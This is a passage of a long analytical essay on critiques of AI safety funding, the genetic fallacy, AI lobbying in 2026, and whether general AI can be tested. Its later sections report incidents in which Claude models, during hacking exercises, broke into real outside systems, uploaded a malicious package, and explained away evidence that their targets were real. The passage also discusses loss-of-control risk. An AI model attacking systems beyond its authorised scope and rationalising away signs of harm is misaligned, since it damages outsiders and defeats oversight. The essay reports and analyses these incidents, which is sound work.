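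Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, started a few months later to oppose it. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to a nonprofit associated with the network, on condition that none of it went to elections. The gift may still help the network's campaigning, because money for a group's other work can free other donations for elections.

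The two sides fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law on the risks of the most advanced AI. When he ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in June 2026, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge puts their combined spending on the race slightly lower, at $21.3 million, which is 42% of everything the two networks spent on primaries. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

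This contest fits poorly with the claim that companies welcome laws about catastrophic risk because such laws distract from present harms. Andreessen and Brockman put tens of millions of dollars into a network that tried to end the career of someone who had written such a law. Anthropic's money went to the other side, so the industry was divided. A critic can reply that Anthropic may gain from rules that it can follow more easily than smaller competitors can, but that benefit would come from the burden of the rules, not from distraction.

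Neither network got much for its money. Sledge reports that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general election races, and connects their caution to public anger about data centres and jobs. Most of the Republicans either network supported in the closest races lost. In South Carolina, Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, who lost to an opponent who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Those campaigns were about present harms such as pollution and electricity bills, which voters had evidently not forgotten despite years of headlines about extinction.

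Super PAC money can do harm even when the candidates it supports lose. White (2026) writes in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs get much of their leverage from lawmakers' fear of them. An AI super PAC could likewise discourage lawmakers from writing a bill without defeating any of them, and the effect would be hard to see because the bill would never exist.

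### Accelerationists use the funding argument too

In 2023 the argument that rich donors were behind the fear of AI came mostly from the left. By 2026 it was also a common argument against regulating AI at all. *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI* (Strom, 2026), on the conservative site HotAir, connected Anthropic to effective altruism through Bankman-Fried, whom Gebru had named three years earlier.

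The Trump administration has also argued that AI companies gain from fear of their own products. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the administration has attacked effective altruism for promoting AI "doom". In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became the White House's main adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture by spreading fear. Gebru also describes what AI companies are doing as regulatory capture, but she wants ordinary agencies to enforce ordinary laws against them, while Sacks wanted fewer laws. Agreeing that companies gain from this fear does not settle which policy is right.

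Sacks also had money at stake. Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) describes him as having extensive investments in AI and steering policy to the industry's benefit. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups have been promoting the claim that AI safety is a paid influence campaign. Johnston founded a group that monitors AI companies, so he has a side in this dispute, but he concedes that many organisations warning about AI are also well funded. Each side now accuses the other of changing the subject. Forlini reports that critics of the administration call its attacks on effective altruism a distraction from growing public concern about AI.

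In an article that DAIR's reading list quotes, Torres answers the objection that effective altruists and accelerationists are enemies by writing that the two camps' visions are "more or less identical".

This explanation of the election spending leaves out too much. The two networks wanted opposite things from Congress, and a law that makes a company report dangerous incidents has the same effect whatever its supporters hope for in the distant future. Torres has a better point about who paid. Executives or investors with large stakes in AI companies funded both networks. No AI super PAC of comparable size backed candidates who mainly wanted to protect data workers or prevent discrimination, so voters saw an expensive argument between two parts of one industry.

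### Who sided with whom over recent laws

If extinction talk gives companies cover, one would expect companies to use it to weaken rules on present harms, and safety advocates to help them or at least not object. The most detailed test is Anthropic's draft federal bill, which the company had been circulating privately in Congress before Politico published it on 16 October 2026.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend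 a model. Independent evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, but the company they were evaluating could pay them.

These are nearly the same dangers as in the company frameworks, and the thresholds mirror California's. The narrow definition of safety that Silva and Oduro criticise has therefore moved from company documents into state law and a federal draft. The draft would have overridden state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting for advanced AI, but it left state laws on child safety and civil rights in place, so it would not have weakened the main protections against present harms.

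Safety advocates attacked Anthropic's draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared it unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in July. Anthropic's version had no licensing or standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft required courts to consider the harm that blocking a model might do to its developer and users but, as Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out, did not tell them to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Calvin thought the bill would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model.

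Hashim did find improvements on the FRONTIER Act, including rules on company security and on models that escape containment. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his reply, in which he also said that the draft left out some of what Anthropic would like to see in law. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI safety, was unconvinced and took the draft as a sign that Anthropic would accept a compromise that he would not.

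The episode supports the critics' suspicion of companies. A firm with a reputation for caution wrote a bill in the language of safety that would have protected it from regulators. But the regulation it stood to weaken concerned catastrophic risk, and many of the bill's strongest opponents were people who fear catastrophe. Gebru and Torres's phrase "co-opting safety" describes this rather well if safety advocates are among those whose cause the company took over, but poorly if they are supposed to be the company's accomplices.

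The evidence from Europe is mixed. An amendment to the EU's AI Act banned AI "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's announcement *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. Politicians passed this law against a present harm, which mostly affects women and children, while warnings of extinction were more prominent than ever.

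The same amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These duties cover AI in hiring, credit, education and policing, so the delay leaves people with less protection from the harms that AI ethics researchers study. The Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models, which require companies to assess large-scale risks, had applied since August 2025. This order looks like displacement, although the original law already put the rules for general-purpose models first, and supporters of the delay cited costs to European businesses and unfinished technical standards, not extinction. It is unclear whether safety advocates as a group took either side.

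American accelerationists have also attacked laws on present harms without mentioning extinction. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 against state AI laws singled out a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. He justified the order by appealing to innovation and competition with China.

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, has done something close to what Gebru recommended in 2023. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of that law, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Talk of safety did not protect the companies from this investigation and may even have exposed them to it, because a firm that advertises its caution can be accused of deception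 if its products prove unsafe.

The investigation is not a clear test either, because the administration running it has its own dispute with Anthropic and safety advocates have no clear shared position on it. Its subject also involves both present and future harms. If a model breaks into a real company's network during a test, the company has a complaint under ordinary law, and safety researchers have an early example of the loss of control they fear.

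## Whether a claim's origins and funding count against it

Gebru and David Sacks want opposite policies, but both ask who profits from warnings about AI. Logic textbooks list some arguments based on who profits from a claim as fallacies, but others are sound, and telling them apart takes care.

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim true or false by where it came from rather than by the reasons for it. Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* points out that the name has nothing to do with heredity, which could otherwise cause confusion in a dispute about eugenics. In an example from LibreTexts' *Genetic Fallacy*, somebody decides that a senator's reasons for a policy must be bad because she got the idea from a dream, but her reasons may still be good.

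Smoking is a more extreme example. It does cause cancer, even though scientists in Nazi Germany were among the first to find the link and Hitler gave his own money to an institute that studied the dangers of tobacco.

The circumstantial ad hominem is a similar mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* describes it as rejecting a position because it serves the speaker's interests. Its example is factory owners who produce studies showing that their pollution is within the law. The owners' interest is a good reason to check the measurements, but the studies may be sound. A related fallacy, tu quoque, is to reject advice because the adviser doesn't follow it. A pause on AI development could still be a good idea even if Elon Musk, who has his own AI company, is a hypocrite for calling for one.

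These labels alone do not settle much. *Ad Hominem and Related Fallacies*, from a Lander University logic course, gives examples of both fallacious and non-fallacious uses of such arguments.

### Who accuses the critics of the fallacy

The charge that the TESCREAL critique commits the genetic fallacy seems to come, in those words, from blogs and not from academic replies. In *Against TESCREALISM*, the philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog asks for specific criticisms "rather than merely amorphous smears and the genetic fallacy". He objects that Torres treats descent from eugenics like an infection, passed from the eugenicist who popularised the word "transhumanism" to transhumanists, and from them to the movements they influenced. By that reasoning, he says, a eugenicist great-great-grandfather would make him a eugenicist. He also claims that the philosopher John Rawls supported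 eugenics, and presumes that nobody would discard all of Rawls's ideas because of it.

Brennan mostly relies on other objections, but makes the same point in an aside. Torres has called for slowing or halting technological innovation. Brennan suggests that Torres may only mean that people should avoid technologies with an outsized risk of harm. Brennan adds that Bostrom originally developed this view, so rejecting ideas because they came from Bostrom would mean rejecting this one too.

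The blogger is right about ancestry but less convincing about donors. Torres had mentioned that the AI researcher Luke Muehlhauser once worked for an organisation that Peter Thiel funded. The blogger replies that if Thiel gave money to the Red Cross, the same logic would condemn everyone who works there. Accepting a donor's money doesn't give an organisation the donor's faults, but the Red Cross doesn't advise the public on whether Thiel's favourite ideas are correct, and an institute that studies AI with a donor's money may well do so. The blogger ends by calling people who use the acronym "fundamentally unserious people guided by ideology", which is an ad hominem of his own.

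### What the critics conclude from origins

Whether the TESCREAL critique commits the genetic fallacy depends on what critics conclude from a view's origins and funding. Arguing that AI will not cause extinction because transhumanism came from eugenicists is a plain case of the fallacy. Arguing that certain experts deserve less trust because they depend on donors who want their conclusion can be sound. The claim that a view has so much money because rich people like it is about causes, so assessing it requires looking at origins.

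Dave Troy, a journalist who took up the acronym in *The Washington Spectator* in 2023, comes closest to the plain fallacy of rejecting a claim because of its origins. In a passage the blogger quotes, Troy writes that alarm about superintelligence originated in science fiction and that some people see in it an echo of race science. But he also says the fear has no empirical support, which could be true or false wherever the fear came from.

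*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), an account of the quarrel between AI ethics and alignment researchers, reports that some people in AI ethics think TESCREAL ideas undermine the "moral and intellectual legitimacy" of alignment research. They could mean that a small group with those ideas should not set the priorities of a whole field, in which case the group's history is relevant. But to show that the group's claims about AI systems are unfounded, they need evidence about those systems.

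Avital Balwit had defended longtermism against Torres. In *A Harmful Idea*, Torres points out that Balwit worked at the institute Bostrom ran and concludes that she was "defending her boss' views". On its own, this would be a circumstantial ad hominem, but Torres also reproduces her whole post and answers it in detail. Balwit's job is a fair reason to be careful about her word on what her colleagues believe, although it has no bearing on an argument that anyone can read and check.

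Most of the critics' claims about origins are causal. In the abstract that the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, Gebru and Torres ask why building AGI is "often framed as an unquestioned goal" and answer with a history. Crary (2023), in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, describes how effective altruism grew from a modestly funded Oxford enterprise into a network of groups directing over $400 million a year. These accounts may be mistaken, but they don't commit the genetic fallacy, because the questions they answer are about origins.

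Causal claims can also be tested. One explanation in *Views on AI aren't binary* is that elites dwell on extinction because they are "unlikely to experience harm from 'AI' unless everyone else on the planet does first". If so, privileged people should worry about extinction more than others do. The available polls do not fit this well, since Harvard undergraduates were less likely than American voters to call the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The surveys used different methods, so they don't refute the explanation, but its supporters have not yet produced better figures.

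### What a funded warning is worth

A claim's funding matters mainly when readers have to take someone's word for it. It matters less when the claim is backed by an argument, because readers can check the reasons themselves.

If 100 of 1,000 new technologies are dangerous, the chance that any given one is dangerous is 10% before any expert has spoken. If an independent expert then warns against 90 of the dangerous ones and, by mistake, 270 of the 900 safe ones, 90 of the 360 warnings are correct, so a warning raises the chance of danger to 25%.

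Now suppose a donor prefers to fund people who are already worried, and that these people would warn about 80% of the safe technologies. They give 90 correct warnings and 720 mistaken ones, so a warning raises the chance that a technology is dangerous only to about 11%. This can happen even if they are all honest, because the donor chose people who would have worried anyway.

| Who gives the warning | Warns if there is danger | Warns if there is none | Chance of danger after the warning |
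|---|---|---|---|
| An independent expert | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| An expert whom a donor chose for being worried | 90% | 80% | 11% |
| An expert equally likely to be either of these | 90% | 55% | 15% |
| An expert who stands to lose by warning | 50% | 5% | 53% |

Funding can therefore make testimony nearly worthless, but a warning still slightly raises the estimated chance of danger. It would lower that estimate only if the donor somehow chose people who warn more often about safe technologies than about dangerous ones. Someone who decides to ignore every funded expert should go back to 10%, not to zero.

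A long list of worried experts may also be weaker evidence than it seems. Warnings from two independent experts raise the chance of danger to 50%, and a third raises it to 75%. It would take about ten warnings from the donor's experts to match one from an independent expert, and that assumes the ten formed their views separately. If they read the same books and went through the same fellowship, the tenth warning may add almost nothing.

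The percentages in the table are invented. Donors seem to have favored worried people when funding AI safety, but nobody has measured how strongly, so a reader's situation will often match the third row.

The last row describes an expert whose warnings go against their own interests. This expert keeps quiet about half of the dangerous technologies but hardly ever warns without cause, so their warning is stronger evidence than the independent expert's. An AI company's employee might belong in this row, since a warning could lead to regulation of the company. The critics think such warnings advertise the product, which would put the employee nearer the second row. The value of the testimony depends far more on these incentives than on anything Julian Huxley believed. The incentives may also differ between companies, since Anthropic and OpenAI's president have funded opposite sides in the fight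 over state AI laws.

### When a belief's history undermines it

In philosophy, a debunking argument uses a belief's history against it. Guy Kahane set out the usual form in 2011. The premises are that a certain process explains why someone holds the belief, and that this process is "off track", meaning that it does not follow the truth and could have produced the belief even if it were false. Someone who reads the time from a stopped clock may happen to be right, but has no good reason to think so once they learn that the clock has stopped. The conclusion is that the belief is unjustified, but it may still be true.

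G. A. Cohen gave a well-known example from his own life. He had studied at Oxford and accepted a distinction in the philosophy of language that, he noticed, most philosophers of his generation who had studied at Harvard rejected. He still thought he had good reasons for his view, but it troubled him that if he had studied at Harvard, he would probably have found the reasons against it convincing.

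An AI safety researcher may have joined a donor-funded student group at 19, and an AI ethics researcher may have had a first mentor who thought talk of superintelligence was ridiculous. If each would have believed the opposite after a different introduction to the field, both should be less confident, though this history gives neither a reason to adopt the other's view. They can then go back to the arguments, ideally with someone whose introduction was like the other's.

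Klement, in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, identifies a case in which a belief's origins are directly relevant. People sometimes argue that a belief is probably true because its truth is part of the best explanation of why people hold it. For example, someone might argue that AI is probably dangerous because many serious scientists fear it, and the best explanation of their fear is that they have seen something alarming. This argument makes the origin of the belief part of the evidence, so a critic may offer a rival explanation, such as recruitment or money. Klement notes that such a rebuttal can closely resemble textbook examples of the genetic fallacy.

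The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction is a single sentence followed by signatures, and gives no argument. Its force comes from who signed it, so critics can fairly ask how the signatories came to hold that view. The same question would be irrelevant to a paper describing an experiment in which an AI system deceived its testers, because critics would have to find fault with the experiment.

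Attributing fears about AI to funding or ideology works only if the explanation fits the people who hold them. Hinton and Bengio had little need for longtermist money, so funding does not explain away their fears. Transhumanism is a poor explanation for other people's fears, because hoping for immortality should make someone optimistic about AI. Yudkowsky co-founded his institute in 2000 to bring about superintelligence, and within a few years he turned to its dangers. Wishful thinking could explain his original aim, but it hardly explains why he became concerned about the dangers.

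Torres's comparison with religion suggests a better candidate. People may enjoy believing that they live at the decisive moment in history and have a part to play in it. This enjoyment could make someone expect an apocalypse whether or not one was coming, but it could equally make someone expect a utopia, so it counts against Andreessen's confidence as much as against Yudkowsky's despair. It also doesn't explain the views of people who came to fear AI reluctantly, as Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving says he did.

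### The same test for everyone

The critics have funders too. DAIR, Gebru's institute, began in 2021 with $3.7 million from foundations including Ford, MacArthur and Open Society. Foundations that support work on discrimination and workers' rights are likely to choose researchers who already think such harms deserve more attention than extinction. If someone at DAIR calls the risk of extinction overblown, readers have the same reason to discount that remark as the opposite remark from someone paid by Coefficient Giving. This reason does not apply to DAIR's published arguments, which readers can judge for themselves.

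Gebru's criticism of large language models while she worked at Google deserves more credit on this test. She lost her job over it, so it is testimony against interest, as in the last row of the table. Her criticism since then does not get the same extra credit, because she now runs an institute whose purpose is to make such criticism.

The reasoning about the donor's worried experts also applies, in reverse, to people who work for AI companies and play down the danger. In the imaginary world of 1,000 technologies, the independent expert gives an all-clear to 10 of the dangerous ones and 630 of the safe ones, so an all-clear lowers the chance of danger from 10% to under 2%. If a company's experts would clear 60 of the dangerous ones and 810 of the safe ones, their all-clear lowers it only to about 7%.

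Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, told people to ignore Musk's fears about AI because Musk is "no computer scientist", then warned of an "existential risk" himself in 2023, according to headlines that Swoboda and colleagues cite. He held a position at Google's parent company, Alphabet, when he made the first remark but had left by the second. The timing fits the idea that his position affected what he said, but ChatGPT also came out between the two remarks, which could explain the change. His remark about Musk is a reason to give Musk's word less weight, but it doesn't answer any of Musk's arguments.

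Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award in computing with Hinton and Bengio, dismissed the fear of extinction while he was Meta's chief AI scientist. Readers can discount his reassurance because of that job, but he has also published arguments for his position, including his view that language models alone will not lead to human-level intelligence. Whether that view is right doesn't depend on who employed him. Because the three prizewinners disagree, it is also a mistake to rely on the authority of just one side, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns about expert disputes in general.

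*Asterisk*'s ties to effective altruism affect some parts of Brennan's article more than others. Brennan speaks as an insider in saying that effective altruists universally condemned Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud and that hardly anyone's worry about AI is based on tiny probabilities, so a reader might want a second source for both claims. The comparison with Republicans and Democrats is an argument, and its strength doesn't depend on who funds the magazine. The same distinction applies to Torres's essays in *Truthdig*. As a former longtermist, Torres knows the literature well and has a motive to show it at its worst, so the quotations are more reliable than the impressions of what longtermists are like. Even the quotations need checking, as the shortened passage from Bostrom about fertility shows.

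The Future of Life Institute is the hardest of these organisations to classify. Musk gave it $10 million for a worldwide research programme on keeping AI beneficial, according to *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019), and its founders and scientific advisers included heads of large companies as well as scientists. Its later wealth came from a gift by Vitalik Buterin that he could not take back. An endowment frees an organisation from pleasing a donor every year, but does not change whom it hires. People who join an institute known for warning about AI are likely to be worried already, so its warnings are weak testimony regardless of who funded them.

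The institute also employs one of the researchers on the Swoboda paper. That has no bearing on their reasoning about attention, which readers can judge on its merits. It matters more for their choice of examples, because readers cannot see which cases they left out, and someone with the opposite interest might have chosen others.

### Power and priorities

The critics' best answer to the charge of fallacy is that they are mainly asking who has power over AI and what that power is for, not whether a forecast is true. The Star's *The fight over a ‘dangerous’ ideology shaping AI debate* (2023) describes Gebru and Torres as trying to turn attention back to bias, the theft of artists' work and the concentration of wealth. Who founded the companies and who funded the research is directly relevant to that aim, even if AI turns out to be as dangerous as Yudkowsky thinks.

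*History and the Critique of Social Concepts* offers philosophical support for this answer. It accepts that many attempts to criticise beliefs through their history commit the genetic fallacy, but rejects the assumption that a claim deserves criticism only if it is false. History can instead be a way to criticise the concepts people use to make claims.

The word "safety" is a good example. Suppose a company announces that its new model has passed every safety test. The announcement can be true even if the model rates Black job applicants lower than white ones, because most company frameworks have no threshold for discrimination. The fault lies in what the company counts as safety. Explaining how the word came to have this meaning requires looking at who developed the frameworks and what they feared.

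Silva and Oduro apply a similar criticism to "humanity". Drawing on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, they argue that TESCREAL utopias promise to liberate everyone but rest on an idea of the human that leaves out Black and other marginalised people. If they are right, a plan to "benefit all of humanity" could succeed by its own standards and still fail many people. The history suggests where to look for the omission, but they would have to show it from the plans themselves, because a concept's meaning can change as new people take it up.

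Defenders who reply to this criticism by arguing that AI is dangerous miss the point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this mistake "irrelevant conclusion" and gives the example of someone who tries to refute the claim that Calgary is Canada's fastest-growing city by proving that it is not the biggest. If AI is dangerous, that is a reason to spend money on AI safety, but it does not show that a few donors should decide which researchers get that money, or that companies should write the rules for their own products.

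The critics cannot ignore the odds of extinction, because priorities depend a great deal on them. Brennan overstates this point by treating the dispute as almost entirely factual. Whatever the donors' motives, it would be reasonable to spend heavily on the problem if AI had a 1% chance of killing everyone now alive, and the critics would be right about priorities if the chance were one in a billion.

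Besides criticizing power and priorities, Gebru says that claims of existential risk are overblown. Whether she is right depends on what AI systems can do and are likely to do. Neither Huxley's presidency of the Eugenics Society nor Dustin Moskovitz's funding is evidence that the claims are overblown.

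## Whether general AI can be tested, and how speculative its dangers are

Gebru and Torres object that AGI can't be tested for safety, an argument that doesn't depend on their claims about the field's intellectual ancestry or donors. A bridge has a maximum load, and a drug has a dose and a set of patients who may take it, so testers know what to check. AGI is supposed to do almost anything, so nobody can list the uses to test or show that it is safe. Gebru and Torres urge researchers to build well-scoped systems instead.

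### One task or any task

A program that predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence is a well-scoped system. Every two years, the organisers of the CASP contest give entrants the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published, then compare the predictions with the real shapes. The test covers the task the program is built for, so a biologist who uses it knows roughly how far to trust it.

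A narrow system can still do harm, as Gebru helped show before she wrote about AGI. In 2018 she and the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini tested three commercial programs that classified photographed faces as male or female. All three misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but one misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Because the programs had a defined task, outsiders could measure how unfair they were.

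A general language model has no comparable task. The same model may help a lawyer check a contract and a parent interpret a rash. Testers can try thousands of questions, but customers will still find uses that nobody tested.

This is a good argument about what tests can prove. Tests can show that a system is unsafe for some use, but passing them doesn't show that it is safe for uses they didn't cover. Tests can cover most of what people will do with a narrow system, but not most of what they will do with a general one.

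It doesn't follow that nobody should build general systems. Companies sell computers without testing every program they could run, and hospitals employ doctors whom nobody has tested on every illness. People rely instead on other protections, such as supervision and legal liability. To rule out general AI, Gebru and Torres must also argue that these protections won't work well enough for it. They might point out that a doctor's mistake affects a few patients, while a fault in a popular model can affect millions of users at once.

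### Disputes over what AGI is

Globaia's digest of the joint paper lists four definitions of AGI. OpenAI's is about economically valuable work, while Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel's requires a program with its own thoughts, worries and feelings. Peter Voss, who says he helped coin the term, defines it as a computer that matches the cognitive abilities of a smart, well-educated person in real time. The textbook authors Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig describe a universal algorithm for learning and acting in any environment. These definitions can conflict, since a machine without feelings could do most paid work and so meet OpenAI's definition but not Pennachin and Goertzel's.

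Some scholars doubt that general intelligence exists. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* quotes the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who denies that people or machines have it and calls AGI little more than "a very good marketing slogan". She says that different abilities can conflict. For example, young children learn quickly and flexibly, but their fast-changing minds make them poor long-term planners.

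The linguist Emily Bender, Gebru's co-author on the language-model paper that led to Gebru's departure from Google, extends the complaint to AI as a whole. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term "AI" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. It covers protein prediction, chess programs, face-matching software, and chatbots. Grouping them suggests that one technology can do all these things, so people may credit a chatbot with the success of a protein-prediction program.

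*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case against AGI as a research goal. Its sixteen authors include Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's ethical AI team with Gebru, and Metcalf. The paper describes six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse, two of which directly concern testing.

The first trap is an "illusion of consensus", in which researchers use the same word and assume they have the same aim. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept contested concepts when researchers know they disagree, as they do about privacy and fairness, and can argue about the values involved. The other trap is "generality debt", named after "technical debt", programmers' term for shortcuts that create more work later. A developer who says that a tool is general can put off deciding what it is for, who will use it and how well it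 has to work. Someone has to settle those questions eventually, often after the tool is on sale. The paper counts eight different meanings of "general" in machine learning, from handling many tasks to handling data the system has never seen.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also argue that vague goals lead to bad science. If a researcher says that a model has "imagination" because it can link objects to their surroundings, no experiment could prove her wrong until she defines imagination. They want researchers to pursue several specific goals, and to involve more disciplines and communities in choosing them. These arguments don't depend on any view of transhumanists.

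*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), by contrast, names Gebru and Torres among critics who risk treating AGI as more uniform than it is. The warning seems fair, because an objection to one definition of AGI may not apply to another. For example, a system that does most office work is much easier to test than one that can do anything in any environment.

The dispute over how to define AGI matters more for choosing research goals than for safety. A tester can find out whether a model can break into a computer network by having it try, without defining AGI.

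### Testing for dangerous abilities

Defenders of general systems can therefore reply that testers can start from a danger instead of a use. Companies already do this for weapons and hacking in their safety frameworks. A common hacking test is the capture-the-flag challenge, which Anthropic describes in its July 2026 report on its own tests. Testers give the model a fictional scenario and tell it that a secret, the "flag", is on another machine in the network. The model has to break in and retrieve it by any method. If a model fails many such challenges even when testers help it do its best, an ordinary criminal probably can't use it for much hacking either.

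This answers the claim that nobody can test general systems at all. It doesn't show that a system is safe, because testers have to think of a danger before they can test for it. Tests of ability also show what a model can do when instructed, but give much less evidence of what it will do without instructions. In 2026, this gap caused harm during capture-the-flag tests.

### Four break-ins in 2026

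In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, Anthropic describes four incidents in which versions of Claude, its language model, broke into outside computer systems. All four happened during capture-the-flag challenges built by the same outside firm. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had given it access. None of the instructions specified which systems the model was allowed to attack.

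In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped after identifying its target as real, though it continued in most reruns. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after trying and failing to abandon its task. Anthropic discovered that January incident in August.

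In July Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation, but by September it had changed its view. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 partway through the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had pursued their tasks recklessly and reasoned in a biased way, explaining away evidence that would have required them to stop.

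The company found no attempt to hide anything, no cooperation between copies of the model, and no goal beyond the exercise. It is judging its own product, though it has published the Mythos 5 transcript and given METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access for an independent investigation. It also admits that its tests before release did not reveal this behavior. It had never tested the model on an exercise that had no legitimate solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

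### What the break-ins support

The incidents illustrate Gebru and Torres's argument well, because general systems behaved in ways their testers had not planned for, and the testers had not defined what was allowed. When researchers reran the Opus 4.7 case with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Defining the scope of a task evidently helps, but it isn't enough. In a later simulation whose only solution lay outside the stated scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

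In *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype*, an essay for MIT Technology Review, Gebru and Bender (2026) argue instead that the hacking incidents were security failures. They say that calling a model "rogue" blames the product for what the company did. Bianet's Turkish version (2026) adds that such talk advertises the product as superhuman.

They are right about responsibility. Anthropic itself believes that the incidents would not have occurred if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. But a security failure explains only how the models reached real systems, not why Opus 4.7 attacked a company that it had recognised as real. Whoever left the tests connected is to blame for what the models did, but the public still needs to know whether the models will attack real systems when they can reach them.

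Other writers on the left took the news of 2026 as a reason to be more afraid. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, an essay in the progressive magazine *The Nation*, Futrelle (2026) calls for fear and aggressive regulation. Gebru would presumably accept the call for regulation.

People who warn about loss of control can also claim some support. AI systems damaged outsiders' property against their developer's wishes, and in one case the developer didn't know for about seven months. That kind of event has now happened, though a critic could call it speculative in 2023. The harm was limited, the models were doing hacking exercises without their usual safeguards, and nobody died. Predicting human extinction from these incidents requires inferring that more capable systems will do something much worse and that people will be unable to stop them.

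### How quickly abilities are growing

The inference depends partly on how capable the systems will become. METR measures capability by a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on its mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models had time horizons of about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. If the doubling continued for another year, the time horizon would be about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

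These tasks have answers that a computer can check, and models do worse where success is a matter of judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. This is partly because companies can automatically reward a model in training for code that works, but not for choosing a good research question.

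Ramez Naam thinks the trend overstates what AI can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's tasks with data that OpenAI and Google released on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task length was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied.

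Progress could speed up if AI systems do more of the research that improves them. METR has studied this at Anthropic, and Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes its conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution probably explains most of the increase. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but didn't take part in the study, calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

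Outsiders can't check most of the basis for METR's conclusion in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence could be read in several ways.

### From a break-in to a catastrophe

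Rapid progress would make AI systems more powerful, but they would endanger humanity on their own only if they used that power against people. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out the main argument that they would. He broke the argument into six steps and estimated how likely each was to hold by 2070 if the earlier ones did.

| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| People can build powerful AI systems that plan and act, at a reasonable cost | 65% |
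| They have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
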